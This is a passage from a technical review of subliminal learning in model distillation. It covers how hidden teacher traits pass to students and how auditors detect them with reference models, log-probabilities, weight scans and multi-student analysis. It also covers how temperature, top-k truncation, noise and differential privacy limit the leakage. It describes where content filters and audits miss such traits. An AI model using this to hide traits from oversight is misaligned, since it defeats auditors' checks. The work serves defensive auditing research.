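Nobody adjusts the strength of an accidental trait to the noise or the amount of data, so its effect on each output stays about the same as the dataset grows. The total divergence therefore grows in proportion to the number of outputs, n, and an auditor with a good reference model will eventually be able to detect the trait. Anyone who has the teacher both with and without the trait can estimate the divergence per output, then use Cachin's inequality to calculate the number of outputs below which no detector could be reliable.

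## Can auditors find the signal in practice?

The limits in the previous section assume that the auditor uses the best possible test. In practice, an auditor may have access only to the training data, to that data and a reference model, or to the trained student.

### With the training data alone

Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the hidden traits in their teachers' text by prompting language models to classify it or by reading many examples themselves. A model given examples in its context could not work out the trait either, and Hadley and Gultepe point out that this was true even with hundreds or thousands of examples. Filtering by content did not stop the transfer. Misalignment still passed through number sequences after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and through worked solutions to maths problems after they kept only those that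 were correct and looked aligned.

All these methods look for meaning, but a list of numbers from a teacher that likes owls has no particular meaning. The list still differs statistically from an ordinary model's, because if the two had exactly the same distribution, students trained on either would turn out the same on average. The difference can be as simple as some numbers appearing slightly too often. Tang and colleagues' Pythia students acquired much of the preference from sequences that preserved only how often each number appeared. A reader won't notice that a number makes up 1.1% of the text instead of 1.0%. An auditor could find this by counting, but only if they already knew that 1.0% was normal, which the data alone don't show.

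Since transfer usually required a shared base model, Cloud and colleagues concluded that the patterns are specific to a model. If so, the model itself might help find them. Hadley and Gultepe fed the original, unbiased model 512 number sequences from a teacher steered towards an animal and 512 from an unbiased one. They found no sign of the animal in the model's average hidden states. But its average gradients, which give the direction training on the data would push it, pointed partly towards the teacher's steering vector, clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. When a teacher's preference came from a system prompt, they found no sign of it in the gradients. Hadley and Gultepe had the correct vectors to compare with, and doubt that they would have recognised the signal without them.

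The automated prompt search in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* doesn't need such a list of candidates, but it too needs the original model. The researchers also tested the search on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher biased toward an animal, diluted with varying amounts of unbiased sequences. It recovered prompts naming the animal whenever the mixture still changed a student's preference.

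### With a reference model

An auditor with a reference model can compare its outputs with the teacher's, and soft outputs make this much easier than text does. Suppose again that a trait raises a token's probability from 1.0% to 1.1%, a shift that takes about 112,000 sampled tokens to detect. The token's log-probability rises by 0.095. If numerical noise makes each reading vary by about 0.05, averaging ten readings from the teacher and ten from the reference model reduces the typical noise in the difference to about 0.02. Twenty readings are therefore enough to detect the shift, provided the interface returns that token's value.

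Most of the evidence comes from research on detecting when a provider has secretly altered a model that customers pay to use, or replaced it with a cheaper version. One way to cut costs is to quantize the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to tell each of four models from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 texts from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. They conclude that log-probabilities give a much stronger signal when the auditor has a reference model.

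Chauvin and colleagues measured how small a change such a comparison can detect. They sent each of two models the letter "x" ten times, requesting one token of output each time and recording the log-probabilities of the top tokens. For each model, they averaged the values for each token, then calculated the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They then shuffled the twenty responses between the two groups many times and counted how often chance produced a difference at least as large.

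They tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The alterations included fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, adding noise to the weights and deleting some of the weights. The table compares the method with two tests that use only text. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

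| What the test compares | AUROC | Tokens per test, in and out | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one output token | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Wording of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two tests overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probabilities over the algebra test is their lower cost. Log-probabilities also revealed smaller changes. Chauvin and colleagues could reliably use them to detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, or the deletion of a thousandth of the weights. To detect a deletion, the algebra test needed about a sixteenth of the weights to be missing, and the wording test needed half.

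The exception was LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Every test performed poorly on it. One LoRA step moved a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. Many experiments on subliminal learning use LoRA, but with far more training. Hadley and Gultepe, for instance, trained on 30,000 examples, whereas Chauvin and colleagues stopped at 512 and used a learning rate one-hundredth as high. More heavily trained models should be easier to detect, although Chauvin and colleagues tested none with hidden traits.

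Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new server software or show what a changed model has learned, so an auditor looking for hidden traits can use it only to decide which endpoints to examine more closely.

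If an interface returns only text, the auditor can look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. A small change in the model may break the tie, so that the model gives the same answer every time instead of alternating. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes extremely easy to detect on tied prompts and almost impossible to detect on others. They find ties by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different answers, which took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial models they tested. Their test detected changes about as well as the log-probability method, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

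### Numerical variation and legitimate differences

Logits vary between identical requests because computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same Qwen model, running on the same software and always choosing the most likely token, produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of one prompt.

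An auditor has to tolerate this variation, which makes small changes harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues had the provider and the auditor use the same random seed for sampling, so that the auditor could rerun the model and predict more than 98% of its tokens. They measured how strongly the auditor's model disagreed with the remaining tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that the provider had set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0. When they allowed the provider to use either of two Nvidia processors, the A100 or the H200, the range of normal disagreement widened and the simplest version of the test could no longer detect this change reliably. It still detected larger changes, such as 4-bit quantization.

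They also found that an auditor who saw only the text needed up to 300 output tokens to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. With short numerical summaries of the hidden states, two tokens could be enough.

A developer who audits its own distillation can avoid much of the numerical problem by running the teacher and the reference model on the same hardware, with software that always adds numbers in the same order. The two models' logits would then be exactly comparable. An outside auditor usually can't arrange this and may not know the provider's other settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest provider may use a different temperature, token cutoff, system prompt or software from the auditor's. A comparison with a single reference set-up would treat any of these differences as a sign of substitution.

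Legitimate training remains a bigger obstacle, because a sensitive test will detect a change in any fine-tuned teacher, whether or not that teacher has a hidden preference.

### Before the student trains

Coverage, the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's displacement from the shared starting weights, closely predicted how much students learned in digit networks. Madl also tested it as a screen to label each case safe or unsafe before training. In the digit networks, a case counted as unsafe if the student later classified more than 30% of digits correctly. In the language models, Madl chose 50 favoured tokens, regardless of how closely they were related to other tokens, and left each one out of the loss. A token counted as unsafe if the student's probability for it rose by more than 0.30.

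| Setting | Cases | Share that were unsafe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit networks | 54 | 46% | 0.997 |
| Pythia-1B | 50 | 14% | 0.94 |
| Qwen | 50 | 40% | 0.49 |

The screen missed no unsafe cases in the digit networks but 70% of them in Qwen, at a threshold that raised false alarms in 20% of safe cases. One possible reason is that Qwen uses the same matrix to read tokens and to produce logits, while Pythia uses separate matrices. The models also differ in design, tokenizer and size, and Madl does not claim to have fully explained the gap.

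An auditor who set the screen's threshold on one pair of models could wrongly clear another pair, so good results on Pythia don't make the screen safe to use on other models. Coverage depends on the student's starting weights, but the masked-token experiments showed that these preferences transfer regardless of those weights.

Since masked preferences pass through related words, Madl also tried to predict transfer from how similar each token's row in the unembedding matrix was to other tokens' rows. This seemed to work on Qwen for a small set of tokens chosen to vary widely in similarity. The set included six matched pairs, and in every pair the token with the higher similarity transferred more. But on the 50 tokens chosen without regard to similarity, the AUROC was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.58 for Pythia, where 0.5 is chance.

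Coverage was better at predicting which trait would pass to the student. Madl took students of six teachers and compared each student's first updates with the displacements of all six teachers. The best match was always the student's own teacher. Both uses of coverage require the trained teacher's weights, which an outsider who receives only its outputs will not have.

### In the trained student

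Auditors can find a preference for a single token more easily after training. Removing "owl" from the loss hides the preference from anyone who inspects the training targets, but a student that has learned it gives "owl" an unusually high probability. An auditor can look for tokens with unusually high probabilities without knowing the trait in advance.

To run Madl's scan, an auditor needs the trained student and a group of control students that learned from teachers without the trait. For every token in the vocabulary, the auditor measures how far the student's probability on neutral prompts exceeds the level expected from the controls, then picks the token with the largest excess. With about 50,000 tokens, some will look unusual by chance, so the auditor compares this excess with the largest one found in each control student.

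The scan distinguished students with a trait from controls with an AUROC of 0.999 for Pythia and 0.996 for Qwen. The favoured token was among the five most unusual tokens in all 32 students tested in each family. These included students that, after a single step of distillation, gave the token a probability of only about 0.0003, five times its normal level. The token was also in the top five in 80% of a larger set of runs, and all the misses involved the same token. When Madl used 30 control students to set a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the actual rate was 6.7%.

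An auditor who knows the token can remove the preference by making the token's row in the unembedding matrix orthogonal to the rows of its neighbours, as in the masked-token experiments. In Pythia-410M, this edit left the model's top choice on neutral text unchanged at every position. Madl found no equivalent repair for an unknown token. Making all the rows less alike ruined the model's ability to predict text before it removed the preference.

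Ordinary training can make a token unusually likely even when a model has no hidden trait. Madl compared the released 1-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2 with its base model. The tokens whose probability rose most included "always", "often", "usually" and "avoid", which are typical of a model trained to follow instructions. To avoid flagging such words, auditors need control students that have had the same legitimate training as the student under test.

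The scan works because the trait is a preference for one token. Madl's audits did not reliably identify behaviours that depend on the situation.

Auditors can also compare the student's hidden states before and after training and look up which tokens the average difference makes more likely. Hadley and Gultepe did this for students that had learned from number sequences. When the teacher's preference for an animal came from a steering vector, the top tokens named that animal, for example "Cats" or "Owl". When it came from a system prompt, the top tokens were mostly meaningless, even though the student's preference was at least as strong. An auditor who saw only the meaningless tokens could wrongly conclude that the student had learned nothing.

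### Finding a trait from several students

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for an unknown trait by training several students from the same base model, each on a different kind of data from one teacher. They assume that the trait changes every student's weights in much the same way, while the skills needed for each task change them by varying amounts. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between students, their estimate of the trait's direction is

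û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

The inverse of S shrinks directions in which the students differ and keeps those in which they agree. For example, three students might have moved by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it mostly reflects the skill. The variance is 0.02 for the trait and 10.7 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely along the trait direction. The auditor doesn't need to know the two directions beforehand, because the calculation uses only the weight changes.

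To find out what the direction means, the auditor exaggerates it in a student model and reads the output. Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they exaggerated the direction strongly, the models mentioned the animal in reply to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

The method returns a direction even when the teacher has no hidden trait, and the most consistent change might be a harmless habit of style. It can also miss a trait that passes through some kinds of data but not others. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless because students would not reliably inherit such a trait. But a student trained on the kind of data that does pass it on could still inherit it.

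### Auditing the version that people use

Developers often quantize a model after testing it, which can change how strongly a hidden preference shows. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained two students on number sequences from a teacher that preferred pandas. At 16 bits, the students named pandas as their favourite animal with an average probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for control students. They then quantized the weights to 4 bits with two standard methods. One raised the probability to about 64% and the other lowered it to about 29%, while the controls hardly changed.

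The two methods introduced rounding errors of nearly the same size, so the difference must come from how the errors were arranged. When Masud and Shefa shuffled one method's errors within small groups of weights, the gap between students and controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size. Both methods preserved more than 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning, so an auditor examining the weights could find the trait almost intact in a model that rarely expressed it.

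Students that had learned the preference from text about pandas were much more stable under the same treatment. The experiment covers one animal and one model, but it shows that the 4-bit version users receive can have a stronger preference than auditors measure in the 16-bit student.

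## Do temperature and top-k truncation reduce what gets through?

Since auditors can miss a hidden trait, a developer might prefer to pass on less information. Distillation software already lets developers change the temperature and limit the student to the probabilities of the top k tokens, and both settings seem suited to this. Changing the temperature removes no information if the probabilities are exact. Truncation removes nearly all of the information, but when Tang and colleagues tried it on a language model, the student picked up the teacher's preference more strongly from short lists of tokens than from the full vocabulary.

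### Undoing the temperature

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ/T − c

where c is the same for every token. Multiplying by T gives T log pᵢ = zᵢ − Tc. Anyone who knows T can therefore recover every logit up to a shared constant, which has no effect on the probabilities. At T = 5, the cat, dog and truck classifier had the soft label 0.500, 0.275, 0.225. From these we get 5 × ln(0.500/0.275) = 2.99 and 5 × ln(0.275/0.225) = 1.00, almost exactly the original gaps of 3 and 1 between the logits. The small error comes from rounding to three decimals. Somebody who doesn't know T still learns that one gap is three times the other.

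Temperature starts to matter when the numbers contain errors of a fixed size. Suppose that each log-probability picks up random noise with variance σ² after the division by T. A trait that changes the gap between two logits by Δ changes the gap between their log-probabilities by only Δ/T, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

Δ² / (T²σ²)

At T = 5 this is 1/25 of its value at T = 1, so a receiver needs 25 times as many readings to detect the change with the same confidence. If the noise is already in the logits before they are divided by T, the temperature shrinks signal and noise equally, and their ratio stays the same.

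When probabilities are rounded to a fixed number of decimals, raising the temperature can make a small logit change easier or harder to detect. A small change δ in a logit changes that output's probability by about pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)δ/T. If the logit for "truck" rises by 0.01, its probability rises by 0.00017 at T = 1, by 0.00035 at T = 5 and by 0.00004 at T = 50. With four decimals, the change is easiest to see at T = 5. Moderate heating helps because it makes an unlikely class more probable. Once the distribution is nearly uniform, further heating only shrinks the change, and the signal-to-noise ratio again falls as 1/T².

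Very low temperatures destroy information in a different way. At T = 0.02, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero and only the top answer is left.

### What temperature changes for the student

Gradient descent doesn't undo the temperature, so a student may learn different things from two soft labels that contain the same information. Suppose that the student's logits are already close to the teacher's and differ from them by small amounts δᵢ. After the usual correction by T², the gradient on each student logit is approximately

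pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄), where δ̄ = Σⱼ pⱼ δⱼ

This is the softmax curvature, diag(p) − ppᵀ, which also appears in Madl's derivation of coverage. It makes a mismatch on a token count in proportion to the token's probability at the training temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.000001 at temperature 1, a mismatch on the likely one counts 500,000 times as much. A temperature of T turns a ratio r into r^(1/T), so this ratio falls to about 14 at T = 5 and 3.7 at T = 10.

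That explains why memorised labels leaked more at high temperatures in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments. The inverter in *Language Model Inversion*, which read log-probabilities directly, did not benefit from higher temperatures in this way. Neither result means that moderately raising or lowering the temperature changed how much information the outputs contained.

Lowering the temperature enough to stop a teacher's memorized data from leaking can also remove the benefit of learning from that teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová trained teachers to add numbers, and one of them learned the general rule. At a temperature of 10, its students picked up the rule from less data and almost immediately. At 0.1, they lost that advantage, and the choice of teacher made no difference.

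Lowering the temperature is less useful for language models, because developers often distil them at temperature 1, where unlikely tokens already have little influence on the student. Tang and colleagues used temperature 1 for all their soft labels, so their results don't show how transfer depends on temperature. But as the temperature approaches zero, the soft label becomes the teacher's top token, and Madl found that masked preferences passed almost as well through top tokens as through full distributions. Lowering the temperature would therefore do little to block preferences as strong as those.

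### How the loss changes with only k tokens

Engineers can shorten a soft label in several ways, which give the student different instructions about the missing tokens. Let S be the teacher's k most likely tokens and m their total probability. The simplest method keeps only those tokens' terms in the loss:

L = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), over the tokens i in S

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. The gradient on a student logit is then m qᵢ − pᵢ if the token is in S and m qᵢ if it isn't. The loss is lowest when the student gives each kept token the probability pᵢ/m and every other token zero.

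If we keep two of the three classes in the example at temperature 1, m is 0.983 and the student's targets become 0.953 for "cat", 0.047 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The student therefore learns that trucks are impossible and that the other two classes are slightly more likely than in the teacher's distribution. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) prove that, for this reason, top-k lists give a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution.

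Another common method rescales both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over the kept tokens, so the logits of missing tokens get no gradient. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, show that the student's total probability for missing tokens can then drift upwards, because the gradients on the kept logits sum to zero and the loss doesn't directly raise those logits as a group relative to the rest.

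Huang and Wei also give an exact expression for what a list leaves out. If we combine all the missing tokens into one "tail" token, the reverse KL divergence splits into two parts:

D(q‖p) = D(kept tokens and tail token) + q_tail × D(within the tail)

Here q_tail is the student's total probability for the missing tokens, and the last divergence compares how the two models divide up the tail. The forward KL divergence splits in the same way, but its last term is weighted by the teacher's tail probability. In one experiment by Tang and colleagues, the teacher's top 1,000 tokens held 98% of its probability. How the teacher divided the rest among the other 49,000 tokens therefore had a weight of only 2%, although those tokens made up almost the whole vocabulary.

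### A preference in a short list

Tang and colleagues repeated their soft-label experiment with truncated lists, using Pythia-160M, which has 50,304 output logits, as both teacher and student. Fine-tuning raised the teacher's average probability of naming the bear as its favourite animal from 0.001 to 0.276. The student learned from the teacher's K most likely tokens at every position in the 20,000 continuations it wrote, using the simple truncated loss without rescaling. K ranged from 1 to the full vocabulary. For each K, control students learned from a teacher fine-tuned on documents that never mentioned animals.

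Transfer was positive at every K for which Tang and colleagues report a result. It peaked between K = 5 and K = 30, where students acquired more of the preference than from the full distribution. At K = 1, the students' perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) was more than five times that of the untrained student. Tang and colleagues excluded these students, so the sweep doesn't show whether a single token per position is enough for this pair.

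Shorter lists harmed language modelling in every pair of models tested, including in the control students. When Pythia-160M taught the larger Pythia-410M, cutting the list from all tokens to one raised the controls' perplexity from 1.73 to 3.13 times the untrained level. The damage therefore came largely from truncation, not from the preference for bears.

The peak also appeared with other preferences and with text the student had not written. Preferences for lions and eagles, and six tree and colour preferences, transferred at every K tested, and for each of them some short list produced more transfer than the full vocabulary. Training on real web text gave about the same amount of transfer as training on the student's own writing, with the peak at the same K. Between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, transfer was almost equal in both directions except at K = 10, where transfer from the smaller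 model to the larger was about twice the reverse.

The gradient formula suggests a possible explanation for the peak. Suppose the ten most likely tokens hold 60% of the teacher's probability at some position, and "bear" is one of them, with 3%. The truncated loss then trains the student to give "bear" 5%. Where "bear" is not in the top ten, the loss pushes it down, but only in proportion to the probability the student gives it, which is tiny in most contexts. Truncation could therefore exaggerate the preference where "bear" is in the top ten and do little to counteract it elsewhere.

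After fine-tuning, tokens related to bears appeared in the teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's, although "bear" itself was not among the 20 tokens that appeared there most. The earlier test, which removed 43 spellings of animal names, showed that the names carried much of the preference at K = 10 but not all of it. Removing the names of ten trees or ten colours had a similar effect on tree and colour preferences, except for pine. Most of the pine preference remained, though it had passed only weakly to begin with.

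### Why fewer bits need not mean less transfer

By the earlier formula, the top ten tokens with 16-bit values can hold about 290 bits per position in this vocabulary. Pythia-160M's hidden state has 768 entries, so at 16 bits each the full distribution can hold up to 12,288 bits. Keeping only ten tokens therefore cut the maximum by about 98%, yet transfer increased. Capacity did not limit transfer, because identifying one favourite animal out of 1,000 takes only 10 bits and the student was trained on up to 2.56 million positions.

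The effect of truncation depends on whether the remaining tokens reveal the trait, and the neighbour mechanism explains why likely tokens often do. A shift in the teacher's hidden state changes the logit of every token whose row in the unembedding matrix isn't perpendicular to the shift, including the most likely ones.

In the earlier example with four tokens, fine-tuning raised "seven" and "eight" by 2 and left "carrot" and "the" unchanged. Suppose truncation keeps only "eight" and "the". The smallest shift of the student's hidden state that raises "eight" by 2 relative to "the" also raises "seven" by 2. If truncation keeps only "carrot" and "the", the student learns nothing about the preference. A short list therefore blocks a preference at positions where all the kept tokens are unrelated to it. Over millions of positions, related tokens will be likely enough to be kept at some.

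Madl's masking experiments left the favoured token out of both distributions, so the loss put no pressure on it. The truncated loss, by contrast, pushes down the student's probability for every token outside the teacher's top-k list. If "seven" became likely in the student at training positions where the teacher didn't list it, this pressure would grow and limit the increase. But the training text rarely includes questions about a favourite number or animal, so the pressure may be weak in the contexts where the preference shows.

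Choosing which tokens to remove can matter far more than choosing how many. Madl nearly eliminated transfer by masking a favoured token and its 100 nearest neighbours, about 0.2% of Pythia-410M's vocabulary. Tang and colleagues removed more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, and transfer increased. The numbers are not directly comparable because the experiments used different teachers, but the difference is consistent with how each method selects tokens. Madl removed the tokens that best revealed the trait, while top-k truncation keeps those tokens whenever they are likely. Madl's approach works only for someone who already knows which trait to look for.

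Recovering memorised facts and prompts depends much more on the tail of the distribution. When a teacher has memorised thousands of random labels, each small probability gives a separate clue to its weights, rather than repeating one shift at every position. This may be why Behrens and Zdeborová's students did worse with even one entry missing. A long prompt can require more bits than a single top-10 list can hold, and the original prompt inverter needed almost the whole distribution.

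Truncation should therefore reduce leakage of facts and prompts more than leakage of preferences. It still gives prompts only limited protection, because SODA recovered most three-token inputs from the top 100 logits, and inverters can combine information from many positions or use the text alone.

### The cost to ordinary distillation

Developers mostly truncate soft labels to save storage and computation, and they have reason to correct the resulting bias even if they aren't concerned about hidden traits. In Huang and Wei's experiments, rescaling the teacher's top 16 token probabilities steadily increased the probability the student gave to tokens outside the top 16. The student then wrote more text to which the teacher assigned low probability, where the teacher's guidance is less reliable. In one run, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from above 70% to below 20% as this tail probability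 rose from near zero to about 0.7. The problem arose when the teacher was much more capable than the student and k was 64 or less.

They fix this by adding the tail token to the loss, so that the student also matches the teacher's total probability for everything outside the list. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different correction. In on-policy distillation the student has already sampled a token at each position. If that token is outside the list, the method adds a term for it, which makes the gradient equal to the full-vocabulary gradient on average. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. The two groups used different benchmarks and teachers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

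| Student | One sampled token | Top 16, rescaled | Top 16, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Meng and colleagues) | 40.7 | 40.7 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base (Meng and colleagues) | 24.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Huang and Wei) | 37.2 | 33.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Huang and Wei) | 15.6 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Huang and Wei) | 44.3 | 42.2 | 44.6 |

Both corrections improve the student, but they should have different effects on hidden information. The tail token adds a single number per position and doesn't show how the teacher ranks the missing tokens. The sampled token restores that ranking on average, so the student can again learn whatever the full distribution would have taught it about the tail, though with more noise. A developer who wants to withhold memorised facts therefore has reason to prefer the tail token. Neither correction was tested for its effect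 on hidden traits, and the short lists already pass on preferences without either one.

Anshumann and colleagues avoid the bias by storing tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution instead of a top-k list. In the simplest version, a token's target is its share of the draws. A token with a probability of 0.001 usually gets a target of zero and occasionally one that is far too high, but its average target is correct. A top-10 list that omits the same token gives it zero every time. About 12 stored logits per position were enough to match full distillation. The resulting gradient was within 4 degrees of the gradient from full distillation, compared with 58 degrees for top-k truncation.

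Random sampling can cut the number of bits without necessarily cutting what the student eventually learns. Twelve draws from Llama 3 8B's vocabulary can hold at most about 175 bits, while the hidden state allows 65,536. Yet the average gradient is the same as with full soft labels, so a student with enough data should eventually learn from both the tail and the likely tokens. For the same amount of storage, a top-k list probably blocks more memorised facts, because it omits the tail at every position, but it also produces a worse student, at least without a correction. Keeping the tail doesn't always help, though. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists noise in the tail among the causes of failed distillation.

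### Truncation as protection against copying

Some researchers have tried to make soft outputs useless to a student so that competitors can't clone a model by distilling it. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced the "nasty teacher", a network trained to be about as accurate as a normal one but to produce soft labels that make students much worse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, found a simpler way that needs no retraining. Their "stingy teacher" keeps the largest few logits of an existing image classifier and sets the rest to minus infinity. They argue that the student can't learn to tell the kept classes apart and so gives wrong answers.

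Top-k truncation ruins image classifiers but is routine for language models, and temperature could account for much of the difference. Truncation does more damage when the outputs it removes have more probability, and raising the temperature gives them more. If we keep only "cat" and "dog" at a temperature of 20, their targets are 0.54 and 0.46, and the target for "truck" is 0 instead of 0.31. Most of the training signal then teaches, falsely, that trucks are impossible, and little of it teaches the difference between cats and dogs. At temperature 1, the target for "truck" is wrong by only 0.017.

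A distorted output may still contain the information its owner wants to hide. *Distilling the Undistillable* (2022) recovered useful knowledge from nasty teachers by transforming their logits before training the student. One of its two methods uses a high temperature to reduce the confusion that the nasty teacher adds to the wrong classes. Removing logits is harder to reverse than distorting them, because missing values can't be transformed. But a stingy teacher, which removes logits, hides information by making distillation fail, so it doesn't help a developer who wants the student to learn everything except a hidden trait.

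## Do noise and rounding reduce what gets through?

A developer who wants to pass on less hidden information can also add random noise to the teacher's logits or round them. Unlike a temperature change, these steps can't be undone, so each output holds less information. But a student learns from millions of outputs, and a trait that appears in all of them can survive noise that would hide it in any single one.

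### How many bits survive noise

For a channel with Gaussian noise, Shannon's capacity formula is

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per dimension

where S is the variance of the signal and N the variance of the noise. Suppose that a trait shifts each logit by about 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Then S/N is 0.01, and each dimension can carry 0.0072 bits. Llama 3 8B's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, which gives about 29 bits per position.

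That figure is correct if the noise enters the hidden state and the trait shifts each entry by a tenth of the noise. It is far too low if the developer adds independent noise to each of the 128,256 finished logits. The trait's shifts stay within the 4,096-dimensional space that the unembedding matrix allows, while the noise spreads over all 128,256 dimensions. A receiver who knows the matrix can project the logits onto that space and discard the rest, which removes about 97% of the noise and none of the signal. The squared shifts add up to 128,256 × 0.01 ≈ 1,283. Spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.313 per dimension, against a noise variance of 1:

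4,096 × ½ log₂(1.313) ≈ 805 bits

Noise therefore removes much more information if the developer adds it before the final layer.

Both figures assume a sender who can choose the shifts freely at every position. An accidental trait conveys only a few bits, and noise does little to hide them from a reader who has a reference model and knows which shifts to look for. That reader can subtract the reference model's logits, multiply each difference by the expected shift and add up the results. At a single position, the total is √1,283 ≈ 36 standard deviations from its value without the trait if the noise is on the logits, and 6.4 if it is in the hidden state. Yet this noise is already strong enough to distort the teacher's predictions badly, since adding 1 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by 2.7.

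### Averaging the noise away

If a receiver reads the same logits n times with independent noise each time, averaging the readings divides the noise variance by n, and the capacity per dimension becomes ½ log₂(1 + nS/N).

| Readings averaged | Bits per position, noise in the hidden state | Bits per position, noise on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 805 |
| 100 | 2,048 | 10,269 |
| 10,000 | 13,600 | 23,800 |

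A developer can prevent a receiver from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by computing the noise from the input with a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same noise. Repeating a query then returns an identical output, and the first row of the table still applies. This protects information that only one input reveals.

Noise does little to hide a preference that affects every input, because the noise is independent across inputs and averages out. Even a receiver who watches a single logit needs only about 1,080 positions to detect a shift of 0.1 under noise with a standard deviation of 1, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. To resist averaging, the noise would have to be identical for every input, but then the student would learn it too, like any other trait of the teacher.

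Averaging also doesn't restore the teacher's exact probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a logit of 5 and "dog" a logit of 2, so the probability of "cat" is 0.953. Adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit lowers the average probability of "cat" to about 0.91. A student trained on these soft labels would learn to be less certain than its teacher, however many labels it saw.

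When a developer stores a noisy dataset and trains on it several times, the student sees the same noise on every pass. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of noise in sampled tokens. Their teachers, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B models with a steering vector for an animal, generated number sequences. The researchers trained only one vector in the student, which made it easy to compare with the teacher's.

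The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when it trained on full distributions, but was still far from recovering it after tens of thousands when it trained on sampled tokens. This was surprising because the two kinds of label gave nearly the same gradient at the start of training, as if the sampling noise had already averaged out.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly the number predictions respond to each direction of the vector. Let λ measure this response. Gradient descent learns the directions with a large λ first. To learn the others, it has to keep amplifying small differences in the data, and it amplifies the noise along with them. After long training, the variance of the error in one direction is roughly

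1/(Nλ)

where N is the number of sampled tokens. With 10,000 tokens, it is 0.0001 for a direction with a λ of 1 and 0.01 for one with a λ of 0.01. A full distribution has no sampling noise to amplify, so the student can go on training until it has recovered the weak directions too.

More training on the same sampled tokens can therefore make the student worse. With 500 sequences, the student's vector came closest to the teacher's after 100 steps, but by step 1,000 its error was more than twice that of a student that had learned nothing. With 8,000 sequences, the student's vector came closest after 880 steps. Sampling new answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, so the extra data helped mainly by averaging out noise.

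Noise that a developer adds to stored soft labels should behave similarly. If so, fresh noise on every pass would protect less than noise drawn once and reused. But these experiments used small steering vectors, and students that can change all their weights may respond differently.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns noise into a guarantee. Applied to a trait, it requires that for every possible output y,

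P(y | trait) ≤ e^ε × P(y | no trait)

and that the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Seeing one output can then change the log-odds that the teacher has the trait by at most ε, so it reveals at most ε nats. If ε is 0.1, that is 0.14 bits. The guarantee holds against any reader, however much they know, and no later processing of the output can weaken it.

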